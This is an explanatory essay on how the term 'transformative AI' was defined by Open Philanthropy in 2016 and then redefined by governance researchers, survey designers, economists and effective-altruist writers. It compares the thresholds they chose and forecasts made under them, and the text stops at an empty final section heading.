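# How the term "transformative AI" spread from Open Philanthropy into AI governance research and AI company writing

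## What Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His definition is based on AI's effect on the world, whereas most older terms for powerful AI describe what a machine can do. It leaves fairly open what sort of machine would have that effect. Governance researchers, economists, survey designers and AI companies have since adopted the term, often using it for a smaller change or simply for a very capable system.

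### A funder's question

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion by November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It compares whole causes, such as lead poisoning, factory farming and AI, before committing money. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the criteria are importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to it) and tractability (how much more money would help).

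Open Philanthropy introduced the new term when assessing the importance of causes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tied importance to "hits-based giving", the view that one enormous success can make up for many failed grants. A funder who takes this view considers the highest imaginable impact of every cause, even if that outcome is unlikely. For US policy, Open Philanthropy had estimated such impacts in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year in economic value. Karnofsky thought some causes needed a larger standard of comparison, and proposed asking whether they could lead to anything comparable to the most significant developments in history. He expected that most could not, but thought AI might lead to changes comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

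In 2015, Open Philanthropy still described the technology by its abilities. Its investigation *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* referred to algorithms that could efficiently perform "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform". That description doesn't help a funder much in deciding whether AI matters more than other causes, such as malaria.

### The two definitions

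Karnofsky defined the term twice. The first definition, which he offered as a rough and conceptual one, covers any AI that "precipitates a transition" on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any one of three descriptions:

- **Science.** AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology ultimately gets the main credit for a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
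- **Jobs.** AI systems can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, or both. They can do so without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- **AI-centric technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

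Karnofsky included the requirement that AI work without human help to clearly distinguish the systems he had in mind from those of 2016. He wasn't predicting laboratories without people, and he thought that scientists and machines together might well go faster than machines alone.

Unlike the other conditions, the jobs condition doesn't mention a transition. A system meets it by being able to do the work at a competitive price, whether or not anyone uses it. Karnofsky thought such a system would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, and would probably far surpass people in some fields and so meet one of the other conditions too. Both forecasts are plausible, but they are part of what is supposed to be a definition.

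Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one. Suppose, for example, that AI could do most paid work for what human workers cost, but governments kept it out of most workplaces. The detailed definition's jobs condition would hold, but the transition that the rough definition requires would not follow. Or suppose AI systems proposed hypotheses and designed experiments while people still ran the laboratory, and technological progress sped up as much as it did in the industrial revolution. This is close to one of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI and clearly fits the rough definition, but it is less clear which of the three detailed conditions it meets, since the human scientists are still needed.

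The difference between the two definitions matters because he based his comparisons and forecasts on the detailed one, while Open Philanthropy went on to quote the one-line version.

### Why the existing terms would not do

Three terms for powerful AI were already in use. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys, is AI that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. All three terms are defined by a level of ability relative to humans.

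Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than the three older ones. He thought any AI that deserved one of those names would probably meet his jobs condition. A footnote in the post's original Open Philanthropy version gives the exception, a machine too expensive to compete with human workers, which he considered minor because computing tends to get cheaper. But AI could also be transformative without deserving any of those names. A system could be much better than people in a handful of domains, very poor in the rest, and still transform the world if the handful included scientific research. The definition also doesn't require anything like human consciousness or emotion.

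He gave two reasons for defining the term this broadly. The first was that a narrow but powerful system might bring benefits and dangers quite unlike those of a superintelligence, and a funder would want to know about them. The second was about timing, since there are many possible paths to transformative AI and not all of them require reproducing most of what a human brain does. Because the definition is broader, transformative AI should get a higher probability than AGI of arriving by any given date, so forecasts for the two are not interchangeable.

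In 2016, Karnofsky forecast a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He called this view moderately robust. He was highly confident only that the probability would be at least 1% after a maximally thorough investigation. He relied partly on a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. He regarded high-level machine intelligence as mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI, so these answers supported a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI as well. But he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, and he put more weight on long conversations with a few technical advisers, two of whom later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. These conversations were mostly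 undocumented, and he said he could not expect them to convince an outsider.

For Karnofsky, a ten per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough to make AI a higher priority. If the chance had been negligible, AI would have remained a focus area but a lower priority. His companion post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which reused the title of the 2015 investigation, argued that 20 years is urgent by a philanthropist's standards because new research fields take so long to build. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. The funder's horizon has since shortened considerably. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

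### How large a change

Three years after the definition appeared, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition without already knowing the funder's work misunderstood it. He thought the mistake was understandable, because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was widespread and sounded like the same idea. In his experience, people who used that phrase meant a much smaller change.

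His remedy was a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy available per person, war-making capacity (as a proxy for technology in general) and the share of people living in democracies. All six are nearly flat for most of recorded history, then bend sharply shortly after 1800. The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars hardly register by comparison, and neither do the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" implied by talk of a fourth.

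The figures come from Muehlhauser's earlier study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* Average life expectancy worldwide may have moved by about five years over the pre-industrial period, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial high. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 until 1800, then rose to 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. His example of a change that falls short of this scale is a universal cure for cancer, which would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere. Karnofsky had drawn a similar line for AI in his companion post, where he wrote that self-driving cars might spread widely and matter a great deal without AI having become transformative.

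The chart is a rough historical record. The energy and military series cover only the leading Western and Eastern societies of each era, some of the early lines are smooth guesses at what historians believe, and no long-run data exist for happiness or social life. Muehlhauser published the study as a personal project, not as the funder's position, and he acknowledged that the industrial revolution may not have caused all these changes. These limits do little to weaken the point about scale, which would hold even if any one series contained large errors. A bigger problem is that the chart omits the agricultural revolution, half of the original comparison, which mostly predates the records.

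The chart also adds up two centuries of change, so it can't show how soon after the arrival of transformative AI to expect its effects. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that he did not necessarily expect changes on this scale to have happened within a few decades, only that developments in AI might by then have more or less "locked in" their eventual arrival. The industrial revolution's effects may likewise have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to occur. On this reading, transformative AI could already exist while the world still looked ordinary, and people at the time might have trouble recognizing it.

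Transformative AI does not have to be beneficial. Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, but his detailed definition includes surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his study, Muehlhauser considers a "reverse industrial revolution" that would return human well-being to its earlier level or lower.

### The funder's later usage

Open Philanthropy kept the term but came to define it more loosely. In a 2024 reading list, its staff described transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. They dropped the reference to the industrial revolution and added a comparison with human ability, which Karnofsky had deliberately left out. In October 2025 the funder renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Open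 Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the old name had led some people to think the funder opposed AI development, and that the new one leaves room for work on AI's benefits. The update does not define transformative AI.

By 2026 the global health side of the organisation was also using the phrase. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on health and well-being "in an Era of Transformative AI" offers $10–30 million for work on outcomes that fall short of catastrophe but still break with the past. Its scenarios include decades of medical progress within a few years, which would meet Karnofsky's rough definition. They also include developing countries losing call-centre and software outsourcing as a route out of poverty, which might not meet the definition on its own.

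### Three questions for later definitions

Open Philanthropy's own usage drifted considerably, and other people's can drift further, so it helps to ask the same questions about each new definition. One is how large the change must be. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser set the threshold at a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, while the governance researcher Allan Dafoe soon set a lower one.

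Another question is whether the change must happen or only be possible. "Precipitates" requires that it happen or, going by Muehlhauser's footnote, at least that it already be on its way, whereas the jobs condition requires only that machines be able to do the work.

The last question is whether a definition tests for an AI system's effect on the world or for its ability. This is separate from whether the definition uses "must" or "could". "AI that could cause a new industrial revolution" is still defined by an effect, though only a possible one, while "AI that matches human intelligence" is defined by ability alone. Nobody can apply a test of effects with much confidence until the effects begin to show. A test of ability can be applied earlier, but whoever uses it still has to argue separately that a system with that ability would change the world.

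## How governance researchers redefined the term

The term entered academic research on AI governance in 2018 through the University of Oxford, where Allan Dafoe had just founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). His *AI Governance* (2018) set out an agenda for a new field, the study of how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI. GovAI credits the agenda with helping to define the field.

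### Dafoe's intermediate definition

One section of the agenda is headed "Transformative AI". Dafoe quotes Open Philanthropy's 2016 definition, cites Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for it, and lists both men among the people he especially thanks. He also thought AI would probably bring about a transition of the size described in that definition this century, unless something interrupted its development. But he defined transformative AI differently, as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", because nobody knew which capabilities would have the greatest impact and he wanted researchers to consider a broad range of them. By "advanced AI" he loosely meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018.

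This definition is much weaker. It replaces "precipitates" with "could lead to", so the change only has to be possible. It also replaces the comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions with "radical", without indicating how much change is radical. Because of the "or", a radical change in power is now enough, even if wealth and welfare stay roughly the same.

Dafoe defended the choice in a footnote. He wrote that people used "transformative" for changes ranging from the "mundane reorganization of industries" to something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. He placed his own use between the two and called the high end "revolutionary impacts". He argued that a broader concept would let researchers contribute to and learn from the general discussion of AI's effects, most of which was not about revolutions. It might also lead them to lose sight of the most important impacts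 and dilute their efforts. He accepted that risk, partly because small beginnings can have massive effects, and most people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would not have found them revolutionary.

The steam engine example supports writing "could", since nobody can recognise a revolutionary technology at the start, but it does not support accepting a smaller change. The steam engine did help cause an industrial revolution, so it would pass the 2016 test in hindsight. The main reason for a lower threshold is therefore the wish to join a broader conversation.

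The agenda also conflates effect and ability in its forecasts. Dafoe writes that AI experts saw a chance of about 10% within a decade, and 25% within two, of capabilities that could transform welfare, wealth or power as much as the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution. He explains in a footnote that the experts were forecasting AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. His definition of transformative AI requires far less, so the figures are at best a lower bound on its probability.

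A footnote in the AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Transformative AI*, last updated in September 2023, describes the Centre for the Governance of AI as "reusing" Karnofsky's definition in 2018. The centre's agenda did quote that definition, but Dafoe deliberately included changes smaller than the industrial revolution. Readers who rely on the footnote could easily miss this and assume that the centre's work on transformative AI was only about changes on that scale.

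### A definition by ability

Three months before the agenda came out, the political scientist Michael Horowitz used the term in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article about AI and military strength. He placed AI systems on a continuum from narrow programs such as AlphaGo, which only plays Go, to a superintelligent form of AGI. Transformative AI lies in the middle, perhaps closer to AGI. It is not confined to one narrow task, but it "falls short of achieving superintelligence".

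This definition describes only what a system can do and no longer mentions effects on the world. Horowitz cites slides from a talk by Dafoe as his source for the term, rather than Open Philanthropy, so he seems to have picked it up second-hand. His article is about narrow AI, which he thought was the kind most likely to affect armed forces over the following two decades, and he mentions transformative AI mainly to specify what he is leaving out.

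Horowitz's definition fits poorly with the rest of his article, where he calls AI "the ultimate enabler" and compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. It excludes narrow systems, however much they change the balance of power, whereas Karnofsky had defined the term by effects partly to include narrow systems with enormous consequences. It also excludes superintelligence, which Dafoe expected to enable changes more profound than the industrial revolution. Yet an ordinary chatbot of 2026, which can write software and discuss medieval history, easily meets Horowitz's definition.

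### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone made the most systematic attempt to clarify the term in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They compared four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's and Dafoe's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe had not explained what makes a change radical. Karnofsky had given examples, but they left unclear what it would take for an advance in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also collected looser uses from outside the field. A Deloitte report described how AI was "transforming the financial ecosystem", and the White House had suggested that AI was quickly transforming American life and business.

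Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still thought the term worth keeping because it draws attention to a wide range of powerful systems, not only human-like ones. They divided it into levels based on the history of technology. Electricity, nuclear weapons and steam power all led to practically irreversible change, because societies came to depend on them or plan around them and could not realistically go back. They required such change before calling any technology transformative. They then distinguished changes by breadth, meaning how many areas of life they reach, and extremity, meaning how large they are for their time. Electricity altered almost every part of life, whereas nuclear weapons mainly altered war and international politics. The industrial revolution was more extreme than either, since it changed the course of the main measures of human well-being. For this claim, Gruetzemacher and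 Whittlestone relied on Muehlhauser's data, replotting four of his six measures from 1700 to 2000.

Their three levels are:

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare and international security. Their AI examples are surveillance by facial recognition and swarms of armed drones.
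- Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society. The analogues are general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, and one sign of it would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy. They thought that widespread use of AI methods already in development might be enough.
- Radically transformative AI could do all this and also shift the main measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Systems able to perform essentially all economically relevant tasks might achieve this, whether as a single intelligence or as many separate services.

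The new scheme uses "transformative AI" for AI that brings a change like the one electricity brought, and "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky had meant by the original term. In the same year, Open Philanthropy was trying to correct readers who took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than the industrial revolution, a reading that would have been right under the new scheme.

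Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose the middle level partly because many people believed that radically transformative AI was hundreds of years away or impossible, and a less drastic idea would let more scholars join the discussion. This is close to Dafoe's argument about the broader conversation. They also thought that AI policy researchers had prepared mainly for sudden, radical change and had neglected what might come before it. They considered it very unlikely that radically transformative AI would appear without any lesser transformation as a warning. If so, how governments handle a change on the scale of electricity could affect how well they cope with a larger one.

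The first version of the preprint, from 2019, had only two levels, transformative and radically transformative. A later revision added the narrow level. The first version graded changes by their "generality, fundamentality and extremity", while the revision uses only breadth and extremity. The renaming was already in the first version, where the plain term meant a change like that from a single general-purpose technology.

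The boundaries between the levels are not very firm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that AI surveillance might lead to lasting authoritarian rule, or autonomous weapons to a war between great powers, and that neither effect would stay within one domain. They also leave open why steam power and electricity, both general-purpose technologies, turned out so differently, with steam power helping to start the industrial revolution. They put the word "potential" in all three definitions because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance. This makes the labels usable early, but the definitions set no minimum probability for the effect. A drone swarm with a one per cent chance of setting off a civilisation-changing war would arguably qualify for the top level.

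Not everyone who cited the scheme used it. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, credit Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone with advising researchers to prefer "transformative AI" to terms such as AGI. They then use it for any AI that could bring "significant and far-reaching transformations across civilization", a phrase that could fit either of the upper two levels. They clearly borrowed the term and the reason for using it, but not the distinctions between levels.

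### Two cases under four definitions

The definitions differ widely, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, AI has effects like those of electricity. Nearly every industry and household comes to depend on it, and productivity rises across the economy. In the second, military AI has effects like those of nuclear weapons. It permanently changes how great powers think about war, but the economy and most people's daily lives change little.

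| Whose definition | AI with effects like electricity's | Military AI with effects like nuclear weapons' |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Probably not transformative | Probably not transformative |
| Dafoe | Probably transformative | Transformative |
| Horowitz | Depends on what the systems can do | Depends on what the systems can do |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Transformative | Only narrowly transformative |

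Whether AI with an impact like electricity's meets Karnofsky's definition depends on how much economic growth is attributed to electricity. Muehlhauser's chart suggests that such a change would fall short. But by his figures, world GDP per person grew nearly tenfold in the twentieth century, as electricity spread, and much more slowly in the nineteenth. Someone who attributes a large share of that growth to electricity could reasonably call its impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AI could also qualify under Karnofsky's jobs condition, but nothing in the electricity case implies that AI could do most paid work.

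His detailed definition mentions autonomous weapons, but whether they count as transformative still depends on the size of the transition. A leap in destructive power would raise war-making capacity, one of Muehlhauser's six measures, but might not change the other five. A war fought with the new weapons could change those too.

A military transformation would easily meet Dafoe's definition, because a radical change in power is sufficient. His introduction uses both the nuclear and industrial revolutions as benchmarks. He also lists ways AI could transform international security, such as making nuclear retaliation less secure or shifting the balance between attack and defence. Electricity is a slightly harder case because it partly reorganised industries, which he meant to exclude, but its effects on wealth and welfare were probably large enough to qualify.

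Horowitz's definition depends on how general a system is, regardless of its effects. A military shift caused by drones and image-recognition software would not involve transformative AI, because those systems are narrow, but the same shift would if a more general system caused it by planning campaigns.

Dafoe's intermediate meaning of "transformative AI" differs from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's. Dafoe's includes a deep change in a single domain if that domain is power, while theirs requires the change to be broad. Two researchers who both say they use the term in the intermediate sense could therefore disagree about whether an AI weapon as consequential as the atomic bomb belongs in their subject.

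### Why law and summits chose other terms

In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. Six of the definitions are for transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, Horowitz's, the middle level from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, and one based on economic growth. Dafoe's is not included. Maas classes all six as definitions by impact on society, although Horowitz's contains nothing about impact.

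Maas sees a practical problem with such terms, because people may be able to tell that AI systems are transformative only in retrospect, once the systems have spread through the economy. A regulator needs to know before a company releases a model, and ideally before anyone builds it, whether a rule applies to it. Definitions that say "could" or "potential" partly avoid this problem because nobody has to wait for the effects. But the regulator would then have to defend a forecast about society, and a company that disliked the result could produce a different forecast.

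The term could also cause difficulty in court. Judges in many jurisdictions interpret the words of a law by their ordinary meaning, and Maas gives "transformative AI" as an example of a term that they might not read as experts do. Judging by the consultants' reports that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected, the ordinary meaning would be much closer to new software in a bank than to the invention of farming. Legislators could define the term in the statute, but they would then have to specify what counts as comparable to the industrial revolution, which researchers have not managed to do precisely.

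These objections concern using the term in legislation, and Maas does not think they make it useless elsewhere. He separates three purposes for defining AI: to build it, to study its place in society and to regulate it. Terms based on effects work well for studying AI's place in society. Researchers can ask how AI might change employment or the balance of power without first settling what kind of machine will cause the change, and comparisons with earlier technologies give them some evidence. For regulation, he finds definitions based on specific dangerous capabilities the most promising, though many of them still need work.

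More measurable definitions can also fail, because a threshold that is easy to check may stop matching the danger lawmakers had in mind. In the 1990s, American export controls set a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second for "high-performance computers". Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and Maas describes the controls as increasingly ineffective despite these updates.

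Policymakers chose terms that describe AI models rather than their effects on society. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI", which refers to the range of things a model can do. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 used "frontier AI". Maas's review includes a definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A regulator can apply that test on the day a model is released, but the standard rises as models improve, so an older model can drop out of the category even though it is no safer than before.

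GovAI, Dafoe's old centre, now uses similar language. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the centre's mission as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", and describes much of its research as work on "frontier AI", including the risks from frontier models and the regulation of their developers. The mission statement is close to the 2018 agenda's definition of the whole field as the study of how to navigate the transition to advanced AI. That agenda used "transformative AI" for what researchers should concentrate on within the field.

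The GovAI report still uses the idea of transformation, but more loosely. Ben Garfinkel, the centre's executive director, writes in it that "the transformation has begun", and points to changes in how people write software, the hours ordinary people spend talking to chatbots, and the use of AI in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. AI that could lead to radical changes would already count under Dafoe's definition, but under Karnofsky's these developments would matter only as early signs of something far larger.

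## Surveys, economic studies and cause prioritisation

Dafoe could leave "radical" undefined because he was setting out a field of research. Anyone who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, or weighs it against other problems, has to define it more precisely. Two numerical thresholds came into use in 2019 and 2020: AI that replaces people in half of all economically useful work, and AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. AI could meet either threshold without meeting the other.

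### Half of all economically useful work

The 50% threshold comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), a survey of AI researchers. It defined the term as AI that "significantly transforms society by replacing humans for a large portion" of economically useful work, and set a large portion at 50% or more. The number resembles Karnofsky's jobs condition, but the paper does not cite him. According to a footnote, the "AI strategy community" had not agreed on a threshold. Gruetzemacher had run a seminar at GovAI, so he may well have met the term there, though the number could be his own.

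The survey took place at three conferences in the summer of 2018: two general meetings on AI and machine learning in Stockholm, and one on human-level AI in Prague. The researchers approached attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses. They received 203 responses, 164 of them complete.

Respondents never saw the words "transformative AI". They were asked when it would be feasible for AI systems to do a given percentage of "human tasks" at or above the level of a typical human. These were all the distinct tasks that people were then paid to do. A job includes many tasks, so AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

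The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks in 2018, and expected 40% within five years and 60% within ten. The median forecasts for AI systems that could collectively do half of all tasks were a 10% chance within five years, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within 28.5. The median forecasts also put a 50% chance on AI reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years, and on it reaching 99% within 50 years. People at the Prague conference expected all these milestones sooner.

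These are forecasts of what AI could do, whereas the definition requires AI to replace people. The questions also counted tasks without specifying whether a task that occupies millions of people should count for more than one that occupies a few hundred. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that society should expect AI to have "transformative societal impact by the end of the decade". In the next sentence they added that the study was not designed to support conclusions about economic impact, a caveat that fits the evidence better than their conclusion does.

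Small changes of wording can also shift such forecasts by decades. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and others, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. When a question meant to be logically equivalent asked when AI would outperform humans at all jobs, their answer was 120 years. That 75-year gap is larger than the gap in the 2018 survey between forecasts for automating half of tasks and forecasts for automating nearly all of them.

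Gruetzemacher soon had doubts about the threshold himself. In the paper that set out their three levels, he and Whittlestone wrote that the 50% definition gives only a lower bound and that nobody had settled what counts as economically useful work.

### What Americans were forecasting

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov carried out in June 2018. The survey had close ties to the people who coined the term. Good Ventures was one of its two funders, and Zhang and Dafoe thank Muehlhauser in the acknowledgements. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list Zhang and Dafoe (2019) as the source of a definition of transformative AI that refers to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

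But respondents did not see the term, and the main text of the report does not use it. The questionnaire asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". This definition covers only ability, and it is less strict than the one in Grace's survey, which required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. Under the looser definition, the median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

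The 54% should be read with some caution, because respondents may have favoured the middle of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe suspected this on another question, where people's answers implied that about eight of 15 global risks, each harming at least a tenth of humanity, would occur within ten years.

In the two surveys, held within weeks of each other, researchers gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to do half of paid tasks by 2028, while the public gave roughly even odds that it would be able to do almost all of them. Reporting both results as "a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2028" would hide a very large disagreement.

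### Tenfold growth

Maas's review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, lists Ajeya Cotra's economic definition of transformative AI: software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people put it to every profitable use. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy for a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. In Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, her colleague Tom Davidson credits her with a version that sets the threshold at world growth of about 20–30% a year. The link to Open Philanthropy's concept is documented, since Cotra was making her own employer's concept measurable.

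Cotra explained the figure of 20–30% annual economic growth in the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Growth rose tenfold with the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%, and another tenfold increase from today's 2–3% would give 20–30%.

The ratio is the same, but the resulting growth would be far faster than any in the historical record. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in under three. By Muehlhauser's figures, world GDP per person rose at least thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. At 30% a year, with a stable population, it would rise thirtyfold in 13 years.

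Cotra's threshold is therefore stricter than the 2016 one in an important respect. If AI raised world growth to 10% a year and kept it there, the economy would be 45 times larger in 40 years. That surely compares with the industrial revolution, yet growth would have accelerated only three- or fourfold. The growth test also excludes non-economic transitions. AI surveillance that kept a dictatorship in power for centuries might satisfy Karnofsky's definition without changing growth.

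Her definition is more lenient in another respect, because the growth does not have to happen. Cotra pointed out that the developers of such a system might use it for military advantage instead of selling it. It would still count as transformative, even though nobody would observe its full economic effect. Forecasters therefore have to judge a system by what it can do and the effect it could have. Cotra's example, according to *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence?*, is a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs.

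Cotra's forecast was even less directly about economic growth. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, how much it would take to train an AI model of that size with current methods, and when somebody could afford it. She put a 50% chance on this happening by 2050. Her estimate is a forecast of tenfold growth only if affordable computing would lead to AI about as capable as a person, and if such AI could speed up the economy tenfold. Cotra argued for both of these further claims.

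By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. The largest reason was that she had come to think AI might only need to automate programming, because that would speed up AI research and so produce the AI that speeds up the economy. She told the Future of Life Institute that she had lowered her "bar for what transformative even means". Part of the ten-year change therefore reflects her new view of which system is sufficient, rather than faster progress.

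Others at Open Philanthropy described the same forecast differently. Davidson's summary of his research, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, presents Cotra's estimate as an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100. His own estimate of that chance, from an earlier study of historical analogies, was about 20%. He gave at least a 10% chance to AI driving explosive growth this century, and at least 25% to the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100. Karnofsky explained Cotra's method to general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. He dropped the growth figure and wrote of AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". This description is easier to understand, but a forecast based on it seems hard to score.

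### Why the thresholds come apart

AI could take over half of all work without tenfold growth. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, each taking up half of all working hours, and AI takes over the first kind at almost no cost. If all the displaced workers move to the second kind and have the equipment they need, the economy can do twice as much of both, so output doubles.

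This large gain happens only once. If it takes 20 years in an economy that would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, growth averages about 6.6%. Growth would reach 30% only if the whole change took about three years, and would then fall back to 3%. The work that AI cannot do limits the gain. Real economies are more flexible than this, since people can buy more of whatever AI makes cheap, so the gain could be larger. It could also be smaller if many displaced workers never found new jobs.

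AI could also meet the growth threshold first. Scientists and engineers make up a small share of the workforce, so AI that automated only their work would fall far short of 50%, but growth could still rise sharply if it greatly sped up invention. Growth probably could not stay at 30% for long unless machines also took over much of the work of building and running things, so the time between meeting the two thresholds might be brief.

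Growth could also stay slow even after AI could do most work, because an economy needs energy, minerals, land and permits as well as labour. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers how regulation, the difficulty of developing capable AI and shortages of other inputs could affect growth.

### Economists and full automation

Economists have used the term for a more extreme scenario. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews models of an economy with AI systems that "can automate essentially all work". This scenario goes well beyond the 50% threshold and Karnofsky's jobs condition, which requires a majority of jobs or wages. It also excludes his narrower cases, such as AI that transforms the world through science alone.

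In the two-task example, when machines do half the work, the number of people available for the rest limits output. Once machines can do all the work of production, they can also build more machines, and that limit disappears. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Both results would depart from the "Kaldor facts", long-run regularities that include steady growth and a stable division of income between labour and capital. If AI also automated research and development, machines could improve themselves.

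Cotra includes fast growth in the meaning of "transformative", whereas Trammell and Korinek derive it from an assumption about automation. Their approach suits economics better, because "transformative AI would greatly increase growth" is true by definition on Cotra's account. But it also means that their findings about growth cannot support a claim about transformative AI in a weaker sense. A reader who takes the title to refer to AI that does half of all work would expect far too much growth from such AI.

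### The term in effective altruism

Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, knew the term from the start through Open Philanthropy. *Transformative development*, an entry on their main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, defines such a development as one at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and cites Karnofsky's 2016 post. An earlier version covered technology with the "potential" to bring about such a transition. The editors removed that word, so the definition now requires the transition to happen.

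Writers in the movement now often combine the 2016 comparison with a description of what the AI can do. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes AI that can match or exceed human capabilities "across a wide range of tasks". It then argues that such AI could change civilisation at least as profoundly as industrialisation or farming did. Here, change on that scale is a predicted effect of the technology instead of the test for whether AI counts as transformative, so readers can at least see the prediction and dispute it.

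The term "transformative AI" is still used alongside "AGI". In Robert Wiblin's summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Cotra, "early transformative AI" refers to systems that have started to automate AI research, while Cotra talks about whether AGI will arrive in the next few years. Coefficient Giving has kept "Navigating Transformative AI" as the name of a fund, according to the 2026 introduction to Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI*. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, defends the term as a milestone because it concerns AI's effect on society and is "well-defined within the existing AI literature". The claim that it is well-defined is hard to accept, given how far apart the existing thresholds are. The group's own indicator, the automation of tasks, measures AI's ability rather than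 its effect on society.

### A probability from one definition and stakes from another

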